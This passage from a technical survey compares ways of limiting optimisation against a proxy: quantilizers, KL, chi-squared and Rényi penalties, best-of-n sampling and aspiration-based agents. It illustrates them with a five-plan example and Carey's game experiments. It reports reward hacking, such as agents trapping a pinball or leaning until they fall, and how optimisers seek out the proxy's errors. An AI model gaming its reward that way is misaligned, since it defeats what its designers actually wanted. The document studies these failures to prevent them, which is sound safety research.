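If ties share probability in proportion to the baseline, the agreement extends to every q between a and 1. The quantilizer then multiplies the probability of every accepted action by 1/q and that of every rejected action by a single smaller factor, and the tilted distribution does the same at some λ. For example, with a = 0.1, the quantilizer with q = 0.111 chooses an accepted action 90% of the time and matches the tilted distribution at λ = 0.23. The two rules differ only when some accepted actions can score higher than others,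 because optimising with a KL penalty raises the probability of the best actions by a larger factor than that of the merely good ones.

### Best-of-n sampling

One can run a quantilizer on a language model by drawing outputs until one passes a threshold that only the best fraction q of the model's outputs pass. This takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this procedure rewind-and-repeat and show how to estimate its divergence from the model without knowing q. If the M-th draw is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), and its average over many runs equals the true divergence.

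The more common procedure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution. Let F(x) be the chance that a baseline draw scores no better than x, and G(x) the chance that it scores strictly worse. The winner scores no better than x only if all n draws do, so, without ties, x wins with probability

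F(x)ⁿ − G(x)ⁿ.

Any rule that chooses one of n baseline draws can output x only if at least one of the draws produces x, which has probability at most n × p0(x). So the density ratio is at most n, and Taylor's guarantee holds with n in place of 1/q.

Take n = 10, and suppose that every individual output is rare. An output at percentile u of the baseline's scores then has a density ratio of 10u⁹:

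| Percentile of the score | Density ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 90 | 3.9 |
| 77 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.02 |

Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winner's distribution gives ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for ten draws is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers had long used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 and is 0.69 nats at n = 10, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

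The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include repeats. If no output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.00018 nats for ten draws and a δ of one in a million. Beirami and colleagues found larger errors on prompts with a short, obvious answer, such as a request for the capital of France.

On the five plans, the best of ten draws has these results beside those of the 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same cap of 10:

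| Rule | Expected proxy cost | Expected hidden harm | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 5.37 | 10.0 | 1.30 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 4.96 | 10 | 1.75 |

The quantilizer does better on the proxy, as the optimality theorem requires, but it moves further from the baseline.

At the same KL divergence from the baseline, best-of-n has a higher win rate than a quantilizer. The win rate, which Beirami and colleagues use to measure success, is the chance of scoring higher than a fresh draw from the baseline. When every output is rare, it is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − q/2 for a quantilizer. Best-of-n with ten draws has a win rate of 91% and a divergence of 1.40 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.246 and a win rate of 88%, but its largest density ratio is only 4.1 and it needs only 4.1 draws on average. Beirami and colleagues favour best-of-n because they treat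 a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept its abilities. A designer who fears a rare hidden harm should care more about the largest ratio, and may reasonably prefer the quantilizer.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects these samplers to the KL penalty. Its method draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−C/λ). As n grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the tilted distribution, and the divergence between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.5 and ten draws, the divergence is at most 0.13 nats.

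The cap of n still applies, so the approximation can be safer than the exact tilted distribution. With the five plans at λ = 2, plan E has a probability of 4.2% under the exact distribution and at most 1% under the ten-draw approximation.

These caps are loose when n is large. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can be optimal for a well-chosen n if the baseline covers good responses well enough, but suffers from reward hacking when n is large. Soft best-of-n may reduce this problem. In experiments in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), it overoptimised a weak reward model less than ordinary best-of-n did.

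Sampling also becomes impractical when q is very small. If q is one in a billion, the threshold procedure needs a billion draws on average, so a designer would want an algorithm that searches for good actions directly. But nothing ensures that such a search respects the cap on each action's probability. A possible compromise is to protect only against harms that a model could be trained to recognise, and to train the agent against an opponent that looks for them. This would give up the guarantee for every other kind of harm.

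### Choosing q

The best q depends on k, which the designer doesn't know. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly picks mediocre actions. If q is too small, the few actions left may score well only because the proxy is wrong about them. Counting both proxy cost and harm, the five-plan quantilizer does better than the baseline for any q between about 0.33 and 1, and worse below that. In other problems no q works because every high-scoring action is harmful, which is a fault in the proxy.

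To succeed reliably, a quantilizer needs q to be no larger than the baseline's success rate, so its bound on harm is weaker for harder tasks. If people manage a task one time in ten, q = 0.1 is enough, and harm rises at most tenfold. For a research problem that people solve one time in a million, the guarantee allows harm to rise a millionfold. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do fairly often but want done more reliably. A KL penalty has the same problem, since succeeding every time at a one-in-a-million task requires at least 13.8 nats of KL divergence from the baseline.

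Carey examines the assumption that hidden harm is never negative. Suppose instead that some actions bring hidden benefits of up to c, and that the average hidden harm under the baseline, net of those benefits, is at most k. The guarantee weakens to

E_p[H] ≤ k/q + (1/q − 1)c.

With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the limit is 10 if c is zero and 55 if c is 5. The limit rises with c because a small net harm under the baseline may combine serious harms with many offsetting benefits, and the quantilizer may keep the harms but lose the benefits.

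Carey proves that if neither hidden harms nor hidden benefits are bounded, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee. If harms are bounded but benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a guarantee at least as good as any q in between. Quantilizers suit one kind of uncertainty, where an action can be much worse than it looks but not much better. That seems to describe many narrow tasks, but it is doubtful where ordinary actions have extreme consequences.

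### Is it only an optimiser with a short output?

One objection to quantilizers is that they restate an old idea, because a q-quantilizer is equivalent, up to a constant, to a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. By this argument, since safety researchers had already looked at restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied, they should not be satisfied with quantilizers either.

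Suppose the baseline is a random string of instructions. A strategy that takes m bits to specify then turns up about once in 2ᵐ draws, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵐ samples only strategies at least as good as the best m-bit one. Conversely, if a pseudo-random generator produces a list of baseline draws a few times longer than 1/q, the list almost certainly contains a strategy from the top fraction q. The optimiser can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits.

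The equivalence holds for proxy scores, but its first half depends on the baseline being random strings, and nobody would choose that baseline for safety. The harm that a given number of bits of optimisation can do depends on the baseline. Suppose people try to make coffee by steering a robot with a joystick, and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over an accurate model of their behaviour would do better than they do, and it corresponds to a very capable optimiser that controls only two bits of the random seed of an imitated human. If the baseline were random motor commands, nearly all of which do nothing useful, q would have to be tiny for the robot to make any coffee.

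The guarantee also needs randomness, which the equivalence leaves out. An optimiser that picks the best of 1,024 fresh draws uses ten bits and stays within a cap of 1,024. If the list of draws is fixed, the optimiser picks the same action every time, and the guarantee holds only on average over the lists that the generator might have produced.

### Why keep the very top?

If the highest-scoring actions are the dangerous ones, it seems odd for a quantilizer to keep them. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair (2023) asks why an agent shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

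Under the theorems, the band has both a worse score and a worse guarantee than the whole top tenth. The band contains 9% of the baseline, so its largest density ratio is 1/0.09, or 11.1, compared with 10 for the whole top tenth. This comparison assumes that the designer knows only the average error, not where the errors are. One of the replies to Altair makes this point and adds that cutting off the top can be optimal if the proxy's accuracy falls faster towards the top.

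A thin cut also sacrifices little. Removing plan E from the 0.5-quantilizer eliminates the hidden harm, while raising the largest ratio only from 2 to 2.004 and the expected proxy cost from 6.99 to 7.01. If the harm were in plan C instead, the cut would not remove it, but the loss would still be small. Such a cut doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, but a designer who suspects that the most extreme scores are errors has good reason to make it, provided that the slice is much thinner than q and the task doesn't depend on it.

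Always taking the 99th-percentile action is harder to defend, because it gives up the randomness. According to the same reply, always using a fixed percentile can be right if the designer knows the distributions of the true value and the error. The designer can then calculate the best percentile, and the agent should take the action at that percentile every time. But the calculated percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, especially the distribution of the true value.

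Another reply is that the cutoff works for modest tasks such as stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile action is good enough and disasters sit at the 99.99th percentile. It helps much less with curing cancer, where success is itself unlikely. A long chain of 99th-percentile actions is also not a 99th-percentile plan, which is a problem for any limit applied one step at a time.

### Carey's experiments

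Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit.

| Game | Proxy | True objective | Human demonstrations | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
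| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that optimised the proxy.

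The quantilizers beat the optimiser on the true objective in all three games, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation of the demonstrations, which also avoided the exploits. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.

The results also don't match the theory. Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the guarantee, since its hidden term is a pure penalty, but the clearest success was in Hopper, where the hidden term is unbounded in both directions. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems don't cover. The agent has only a sample from the baseline, and the network only approximates the quantilizer. Both are probably serious at small q. One percent of the demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper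 and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network trained on four games will often meet positions that none of them covered. Its behaviour in those positions depends on how it generalises, and the cap of 1/q no longer applies.

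## Other rules between imitation and maximisation

A KL penalty charges for the average logarithm of the density ratio, and a quantilizer caps the largest ratio. A designer can also charge for the average ratio itself, or for the total probability that moves from some actions to others. To compare these rules on the five plans, set each one so that the expected proxy cost is 6.99, the value the 0.5-quantilizer reaches:

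| What the rule limits | Density ratio of plan E | Density ratio of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability moved (total variation) | 151 | 1.00 |
| Average log ratio (KL) | 16 | 0.93 |
| Average ratio (chi-squared) | 5.0 | 1.23 |
| Largest ratio (quantilizer) | 2.0 | 2.00 |

Plan E causes all the hidden harm, and the baseline's expected harm is 1, so the plan E column also gives the expected hidden harm. It falls from 151 to 2 as the penalty on large ratios gets steeper. If plan B were the harmful one, the quantilizer would do worst and the KL penalty best. A steep penalty on large ratios protects against harm from rare actions, and the optimiser must then get its gains from common actions that score moderately well.

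### The Rényi family

Jessica Taylor put the tilted distribution and the quantilizer into one family by using Rényi divergences as the penalty. For an order α other than 1, the divergence is

D_α(p‖p0) = [1/(α − 1)] log E_p[(p/p0)^(α−1)].

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence D_α becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Minimising E_p[C] + λ D_α therefore produces the tilted distribution at order 1 and a quantilizer at infinite order, where the quantilizer's q depends on λ, the costs and the baseline.

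For orders above 1, setting the derivative to zero shows that the density ratio is proportional to

(c − C(x))^(1/(α−1))

for actions with a cost below some threshold c, and zero for the rest. At order 2 the ratio rises in a straight line as the cost falls. At high orders the exponent is close to zero, so all actions below the threshold get nearly the same ratio, as in a quantilizer.

Orders below 1 give less protection than KL. At order 0, the divergence depends only on which actions p ever takes. An optimiser can give every action a tiny probability, incur no penalty, and put the rest of the probability on the best-scoring action, which makes it almost a pure maximiser.

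The order matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the baseline ends in disaster with probability a, and a budget holds the divergence to K. For orders above 1, the new probability of disaster is at most

(a e^K)^((α−1)/α).

At infinite order the exponent is 1 and the ceiling falls in proportion to a. At order 2 it falls with the square root of a. The exact ceilings for a budget of ln 2 nats are:

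| Baseline chance of disaster | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 6.8% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in a billion | 4.2% | 0.003% | 0.0000002% |

High orders have a drawback too, which Taylor illustrates with Sudoku. Suppose an AI system and a person can both solve the puzzles, but the system can't solve them the way a person does. A baseline that imitates the person will then rarely produce a correct grid. At infinite order the optimiser will rarely produce one either, unless λ is very low. At a finite order the optimiser can solve the puzzle, but it may do so by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than the baseline does, so there is little assurance that its method is humanlike.

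If the imitation is right one time in a million, an optimiser that is right half the time must diverge from it by at least 6.2 nats at order 1 (the KL divergence) and 13.1 nats at infinite order. Being right every time takes at least 13.8 nats at both orders. The KL penalty therefore penalises occasional success by an unlikely route less than an infinite-order penalty would, whether the route is clever or harmful.

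High orders are also harder to enforce by sampling. Taylor suggests estimating the divergence from actions drawn from p, which at infinite order means taking the largest ratio in the sample. If p chooses plan E 0.5% of the time, five times as often as the baseline, 100 draws will miss it about 61% of the time, and the estimate will then be too low.

### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence is the order-2 rule in a form that is easier to solve:

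χ²(p‖p0) = ½ Σ p0(x) [p(x)/p0(x) − 1]².

It equals half of E_p[p/p0] − 1, so it charges for the average density ratio. To minimise E_p[C] + λχ², set the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero, as in the KL derivation. This gives C(x) + λ[p(x)/p0(x) − 1] = m for some constant m, and so

p(x)/p0(x) = 1 + (m − C(x))/λ.

The ratios must average 1 under the baseline, so m equals the baseline's expected cost. If the formula gives an action a negative ratio, the optimiser gives that action zero probability, and m changes so that the ratios still average 1.

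For the five plans, m is 8.496, so at λ = 2 the chi-squared penalty gives plan E a ratio of 1 + 8.496/2, or 5.2, compared with 41.7 under the KL penalty. At λ = 1, the chi-squared optimiser never chooses plan A and gives plan E a ratio of 9, compared with 418 under KL. It is also less affected by large scoring errors. When an error gives plan E a proxy cost of −20, the chi-squared optimiser at λ = 2 chooses plan E 1.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the KL optimiser.

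The difference comes from the penalty on an action with density ratio r, which is λ ln r under KL and λ(r − 1) under chi-squared. The two are almost equal near r = 1, but at r = 41.7 and λ = 2 the penalty is 7.5 under KL and 81 under chi-squared. If the proxy costs span a range R, the ratio cannot exceed 1 + R/λ under chi-squared or exp(R/λ) under KL. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

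The penalty is just as steep for a rare action that really is good. On the five plans, λ has to fall to 0.004 before the chi-squared optimiser always picks the best-scoring plan.

#### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared is the right charge when the proxy is a reward model fitted to a limited sample from the baseline. Let e(x) be the model's error on action x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

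E_p[|e|] = E_p0[(p/p0)|e|] ≤ √(1 + 2χ²) × √E_p0[e²].

A developer can estimate the last factor, the model's typical error on baseline actions, if reliable labels exist. The chi-squared divergence then limits how much worse the model can be on the optimiser's actions. A KL limit gives no such bound from the typical error alone.

χPO modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers with the better one marked. DPO inverts the tilted-distribution formula to treat λ log r as the reward implied by the model, where r is the density ratio, and adjusts the model until these rewards fit the marked preferences. χPO replaces log r with r + log r. The r term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the log term from a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty alone can set an answer's probability to zero, in which case the ratio no longer determines the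 reward. Adding any positive amount of the KL penalty prevents this.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and λ tuned for a chosen policy, χPO's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(c/n), where c is the policy's average density ratio. χPO can therefore do at least nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO's error instead depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent.

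Their example has four actions. The baseline takes an ordinary action, with reward ½, half the time, and each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n). One rare action has reward 1 and the other 0. The fourth action also has reward 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare action appears in the data, so the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the KL optimiser almost always picks the worthless rare action and loses about ½ compared with the ordinary action. An optimiser with the mixed penalty picks it about 0.24% of the time and loses about 0.001.

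A larger λ would prevent the KL optimiser's failure in this small example. At λ = 0.11, it loses only about 0.01. Huang and colleagues extend the result with a more complex construction in which no λ works for DPO.

The guarantee's constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best λ depends on quantities that the designer cannot observe. Choosing λ proportional to 1/√n does not require knowing them, but the bound then grows with c instead of √c. The theorem also covers only errors from too little data. If the people who compared the answers all missed the same harm, collecting more comparisons would not reveal it.

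### Why a total variation limit fails

A total variation limit caps how much probability moves but, unlike the other penalties, does not depend on where it moves. Moving 0.1 of probability to a plan with baseline probability 0.5 counts the same toward the limit as moving 0.1 to a plan with baseline probability near zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem about this limit by shifting probability between two actions. Suppose the optimiser's distribution p makes action x more likely than the baseline does, although action y has a better proxy score. Moving a small amount ε of probability from x to y reduces the distance by ε at x and increases it by at most ε at y, so the new distribution stays within the limit and scores better. Therefore p was not optimal, and at the optimum only actions with the best possible score can be more likely than under the baseline.

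A designer can't fix this by adjusting a penalty of λ per unit of probability moved. Shifting probability from plan A to plan E improves the optimiser's objective by 10 per unit, so the optimiser stays at the baseline when λ is above 10. When λ is between 8 and 10, it moves all of plan A's probability to plan E, and expected harm jumps from 1 to 501.

The limit keeps average harm from rising by more than the probability moved times the difference between the highest and lowest harm. On the five plans, the optimiser raises average harm by this maximum, because the best-scoring plan is also the most harmful.

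### Penalties as protection against an opponent

Each of these penalties is equivalent to assuming that an opponent can tamper with the proxy in certain ways. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) derived the KL version for a single choice. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues extended it to other divergences and to sequences of choices in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022).

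In the KL version, the opponent sees p and then adds an amount Δ(x) to the cost of each action. The amounts may be positive or negative, but they have to satisfy

E_p0[exp(Δ/λ)] ≤ 1.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = Δ/λ gives

E_p[Δ] ≤ λ KL(p‖p0) + λ log E_p0[exp(Δ/λ)].

The constraint makes the last term zero or negative, so tampering can never add more than λ KL(p‖p0) to the expected cost. The opponent can reach this limit by choosing Δ(x) = λ log[p(x)/p0(x)], which is allowed because its exponential average is Σ p(x) = 1. Therefore

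E_p[C] + λ KL(p‖p0) = max over allowed Δ of E_p[C + Δ].

Minimising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the worst expected cost the opponent can cause. At the optimum, every action has the same cost after tampering, which game theorists call indifference. This is the surcharge rule again. For the five plans at λ = 2, the opponent adds 7.46 to plan E's cost and 3.46 to plan D's, and subtracts 2.54 from plan A's. After tampering, all five plans have a cost of 7.46.

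This λ gives little protection. Under the constraint, the opponent can raise the cost of one action only by lowering the cost of others, and even with unlimited decreases it can add at most λ ln(1/p0(x)) to the cost of action x. For plan E at λ = 2, this limit is 13.8, while the real hidden harm is 1,000. The constraint allows an error that large on plan E only if λ is at least 145, and at that λ the optimiser barely leaves the baseline.

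Other penalties correspond to other sets of errors. In this table, errors are measured from their baseline average, except in the last row:

| Penalty | Errors it guards against |
|---|---|
| Total variation | Errors whose values span a limited range, however common the affected actions are |
| KL | Errors whose exponential average under the baseline is limited |
| Chi-squared | Errors with limited variance under the baseline |
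| Largest density ratio | Errors with limited average size under the baseline |

The choice of divergence determines which errors the penalty protects against. Total variation is a reasonable penalty when we know only that errors span at most M, provided λ is set to M. With M = 1,000, the optimiser would stay at the baseline. Problems arise when λ is smaller than the errors. The condition on errors gets weaker down the other three rows, so a penalty further down can protect against heavy-tailed errors that KL does not.

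One critic of this approach points out that almost any sensible penalty is optimal against some opponent, so the existence of such an opponent is no argument for a penalty. A designer has to ask whether the errors the opponent can choose resemble the mistakes the proxy actually makes. For KL, the exponential condition is hard to check against anything a person could observe.

#### An opponent who changes beliefs

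In all these cases the opponent changes the costs themselves, and the baseline determines how far. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider an opponent who changes what the designer believes about the costs. Their starting point is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible scores, for example the scores from several separately trained models. For each answer, the opponent may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays κ times the KL divergence between the two. In cost form, the result is an effective cost of

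κ log E[exp(C/κ)],

where the average is over the designer's uncertainty about that one answer. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, this equals the mean cost plus the variance divided by 2κ.

If eight of ten models assign an answer a cost of 0 and the other two assign it a cost of 1, the effective cost is the mean, 0.2, when κ is very large. It is 0.41 at κ = 0.5 and approaches 1, the highest of the ten costs, as κ falls to zero. The normal formula is a poor substitute when κ is small. At κ = 0.05 it gives 1.8, which is higher than any of the ten costs, while the exact value is 0.92.

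The two opponents protect against different mistakes. If all ten models give plan E the same wrong score, the opponent who changes beliefs can do nothing, but a KL penalty against the baseline still discourages choosing plan E often, because the plan is rare under the baseline. If the models' scores differ on a common action, the opponent who changes beliefs gives protection and the KL penalty gives little. Hahami and colleagues use the same weight for both penalties for simplicity, but note that the two weights serve different purposes and need not be equal.

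They also found that the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty has the opposite effect. Treating exp(−C/κ) as evidence and averaging it over the uncertainty in C gives an effective cost of 0.09 at κ = 0.5 for the answer described above, less than half its mean cost. A designer who follows that reading without adding any caution would reward answers for having uncertain costs.

### Setting q from a generalisation bound

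Jeremy Gillen's January 2023 rule, one of the soft-optimisation proposals in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, starts from a generalisation bound for the proxy, a limit on a model's average error on new examples from its training distribution. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on examples held back from training.

Gillen's proxy gives each action a probability density φ over its possible true values. The bound says that, on average under the baseline, −log φ(true value) is at most B. This loss is small when the proxy gave the truth a high density. Densities can exceed 1, which would make the loss negative, so Gillen adds a constant c that keeps it at or above zero. The quantilizer argument then applies, and for any p whose density ratios stay below 1/q,

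E_p[loss] + c ≤ (B + c)/q.

The agent considers every assignment of true values that satisfies this inequality and picks the p whose average value is highest in the worst case. A smaller q lets it favour better-scoring actions, but also admits assignments in which the proxy is further from the true values. The best q balances these two effects, and the agent optimises harder as the proxy gets more accurate. Taylor's rule for choosing q works the same way with a simpler bound, the average error k.

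Taylor's bound always leads to a quantilizer. Gillen's often does too, but in some of the simulated cases the agent also cut off the highest-scoring actions because their estimates were too noisy. This is a principled reason to trim the top of the distribution, as long as φ correctly represents where the noise is.

The rule needs a trustworthy bound, which is hard to get. Theoretical bounds for neural networks tend to be loose. One that Gillen cites limits a digit classifier's error to about 16%, when the estimated true error is 1.8%. In the simulations, Gillen assumed a bound more than ten times the actual loss. Held-back examples give tighter bounds, but only if people can judge the true value of those examples and the baseline stays the same. Even then, the examples can easily miss a harm as rare as plan E's.

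Critics also objected that the rule limits the damage from Goodhart's law without removing it, since the agent still selects to some extent for errors in its favour. They added that developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation, because each increase looks harmless until one causes harm. Gillen accepted both points but saw a slight benefit in deriving q from theory instead of setting it by hand, and hoped this would make developers less tempted to change it.

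### Aiming at a target value

All the rules so far accept that a better proxy score is desirable and limit how hard the agent pursues it. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig, drops this assumption. *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* argues that there may be no objective function that an agent could safely maximise. The project's agents receive a goal as a constraint, called an aspiration, such as bringing home a certain number of apples.

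The simplest aspiration is that the expected total of some quantity should equal a target. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* stresses the word "equal", because an agent that only had to reach at least the target could still maximise. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. Any target between them is feasible, since the agent could toss a weighted coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise. But that would be a terrible method, because an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, which would give the right temperature only on average.

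The proposed algorithm avoids such extremes where it can. For each action, the agent finds the range of expected totals still possible after taking it, and assigns the action the value in that range closest to the agent's target. It then picks one action with a value at or below the target and one with a value at or above it, and randomises between them so that their average value equals the target.

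Suppose an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can get 3 to 6 apples by walking to the market and none by staying at home. Taking public transport gets it 2 to 4 on average, because the transport fails one time in three. The agent can walk and buy 3 apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. Or it can take public transport and aim for 3.75 apples if it arrives. Heitzig's group proves that the average matches the target whichever pair of actions the agent picks, provided that its model of the world is correct.

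This freedom is supposed to make the agent safe. Many behaviours meet the same target, so the agent can choose among them by general criteria, such as how much they change the world. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once and leaves the same freedom for safety criteria.

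In the five-plan example, the expected harm depends on the criteria for choosing among behaviours that meet the target. The agent can meet a target expected proxy cost of 6 by always choosing plan C, which does no harm, or by choosing A 60% of the time and E 40%, which causes an expected harm of 400. If the criterion is to stay as close as possible to the baseline in KL divergence, the result is again a tilted distribution, with an expected harm of 52. Picking at random among the behaviours that meet the target would not be safe either, since harmful ones may not be rare. Heitzig's group therefore wants explicit safety criteria.

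The approach needs no baseline, which helps where no record of acceptable behaviour exists. But it does need an accurate model of the world and criteria for identifying danger without knowing what people value. The group also wants engineers to write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the world model, which rules out an agent that is a single trained network. An agent that never maximises could still cause another system to maximise on its behalf. The group acknowledges this problem but leaves it outside the project.

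## Choosing the baseline

Apart from SatisfIA's aspirations, every rule so far compares the optimiser with a baseline, which someone has to supply. A good baseline does little harm on average, takes useful actions fairly often and almost never takes disastrous ones. It is hard to get all three at once. Random keystrokes rarely cause a disaster, but they rarely achieve anything either, so an optimiser that starts from them has to diverge a long way to be useful. Records of what skilled people do contain many useful actions, but also any harmful ones those people take.

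### How rare a disaster has to be

Suppose plan E's baseline probability is 0.00001 instead of 0.001, and plan D takes up the difference. The tilted distribution then gives these results:

| λ | Proxy cost, E at 0.001 | Hidden harm, E at 0.001 | Proxy cost, E at 0.00001 | Hidden harm, E at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 8.50 | 1 | 8.50 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 7.74 | 5 | 7.77 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6.22 | 42 | 6.47 | 0.43 |
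| 1 | 2.86 | 418 | 4.87 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 983 | 2.63 | 361 |

At λ = 2, proxy cost and harm now total 6.90, compared with 8.51 for the baseline. With the original baseline, no value of λ gave any improvement.

The odds of D against E are their baseline odds times exp(−4/λ), because E's proxy cost is 4 lower. The baseline odds were 49 to 1 and are now 4,999 to 1, so plan E overtakes plan D only when λ falls below 0.47, rather than 1.03. Useful actions therefore need to be much more common in the baseline than any harmful action that scores better, by a margin that grows quickly as λ falls.

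Making a plan rarer in the baseline helps much less when its score is wildly wrong. If an error gives plan E a proxy cost of −20, making E rarer reduces the optimiser's chance of picking it only from 99.9% to 91% at λ = 2, and from 15% to about 8% with a KL budget of 0.62 nats. Only the quantilizer gets the full benefit. With q = 0.5, its chance of picking E falls a hundredfold, to 0.002%, whatever the score.

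It is also hard to check that a disaster is this rare. To be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.00001, a designer would need to draw about 300,000 samples from the baseline without seeing the disaster once, and would have to be able to recognise it if it appeared. In practice the designer has to rely on knowing where the baseline came from.

### Ordinary actions with extreme consequences

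People know from experience that the overall result of typical behaviour is bearable, but they know much less about what each action contributes to it. Jessica Taylor worried that most ordinary actions might have large knock-on effects, some very good and some very bad, that roughly cancel out. A very capable system might be able to predict which actions have which effects. A rule that selects among ordinary actions could then keep most of the harm and lose the benefit that offset it.

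Suppose half of the baseline's actions each do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half each bring 100 units of hidden benefit, so the average net harm is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful actions, and the average net harm rises to 100. The quantilizer's 1/q bound still holds for the harms counted alone, since their average has only doubled, from 50 to 100. But the bound offers little reassurance here, because the baseline was tolerable only while its benefits offset its harms.

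If the score were unrelated to the knock-on effects, selecting for high scores would leave the net harm at zero. The danger is therefore greatest when high scores and hidden harm go together, for example when the most profitable trades make their money at other people's expense.

Carey's guarantees all assume a limit k on the baseline's average net harm. This means that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show it. Quantilizers have the best guarantee only when hidden benefits are limited. If hidden harms are limited instead, to c per action, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or pure optimisation. For the five plans, imitation guarantees a true cost of at most 8.5 + 1 = 9.5, and pure optimisation, which always picks plan E, guarantees at most c. Pure optimisation therefore has the better guarantee if c is below 9.5, and imitation does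 if c is above it.

If hidden harms and benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the baseline guarantees any limit on net harm. Any other rule, including a KL penalty, makes some action x more likely than the baseline does and some action y less likely. Suppose x does a huge hidden harm and y brings a benefit that exactly offsets it under the baseline. The baseline's expected net harm is then zero, but the optimiser's is positive and grows in proportion as both effects are scaled up. In the tilted distribution at λ = 2, plan E is 41.7 times as likely as under the baseline, and plan A is 0.28 times as likely. If x is plan E and y is plan A, each unit of expected harm that plan A's benefit offsets under the baseline becomes about 41 units of expected net harm under the optimiser.

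These results make quantilizing reasonable only for certain tasks:

- It has to be enough to do moderately better than a person.
- The person must have put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations.
- Typical behaviour must not depend on large hidden benefits that selection could remove.
- The proxy must distinguish the actions well enough to make leaving the baseline worthwhile.

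A narrow task with contained effects may well meet all four conditions. An agent that acts freely in the world probably fails the third.

### An imitator as the baseline

A record of people's behaviour doesn't assign a probability to every possible action, so designers usually train a model to imitate the people and use the model's probabilities as the baseline. Such an imitator may be fairly safe to run by itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they reject six published arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

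An imitator that is safe to run can still be unsafe as a baseline. If it wrongly gives a terrible action a probability of one in a million, the error hardly matters over a thousand actions, but an optimiser searches for mistakes that score well and makes them common. For this reason, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is sceptical about trading safety for power by using a quantilizer. The post argues that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build one, but that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful, and needs a lot of extra computation.

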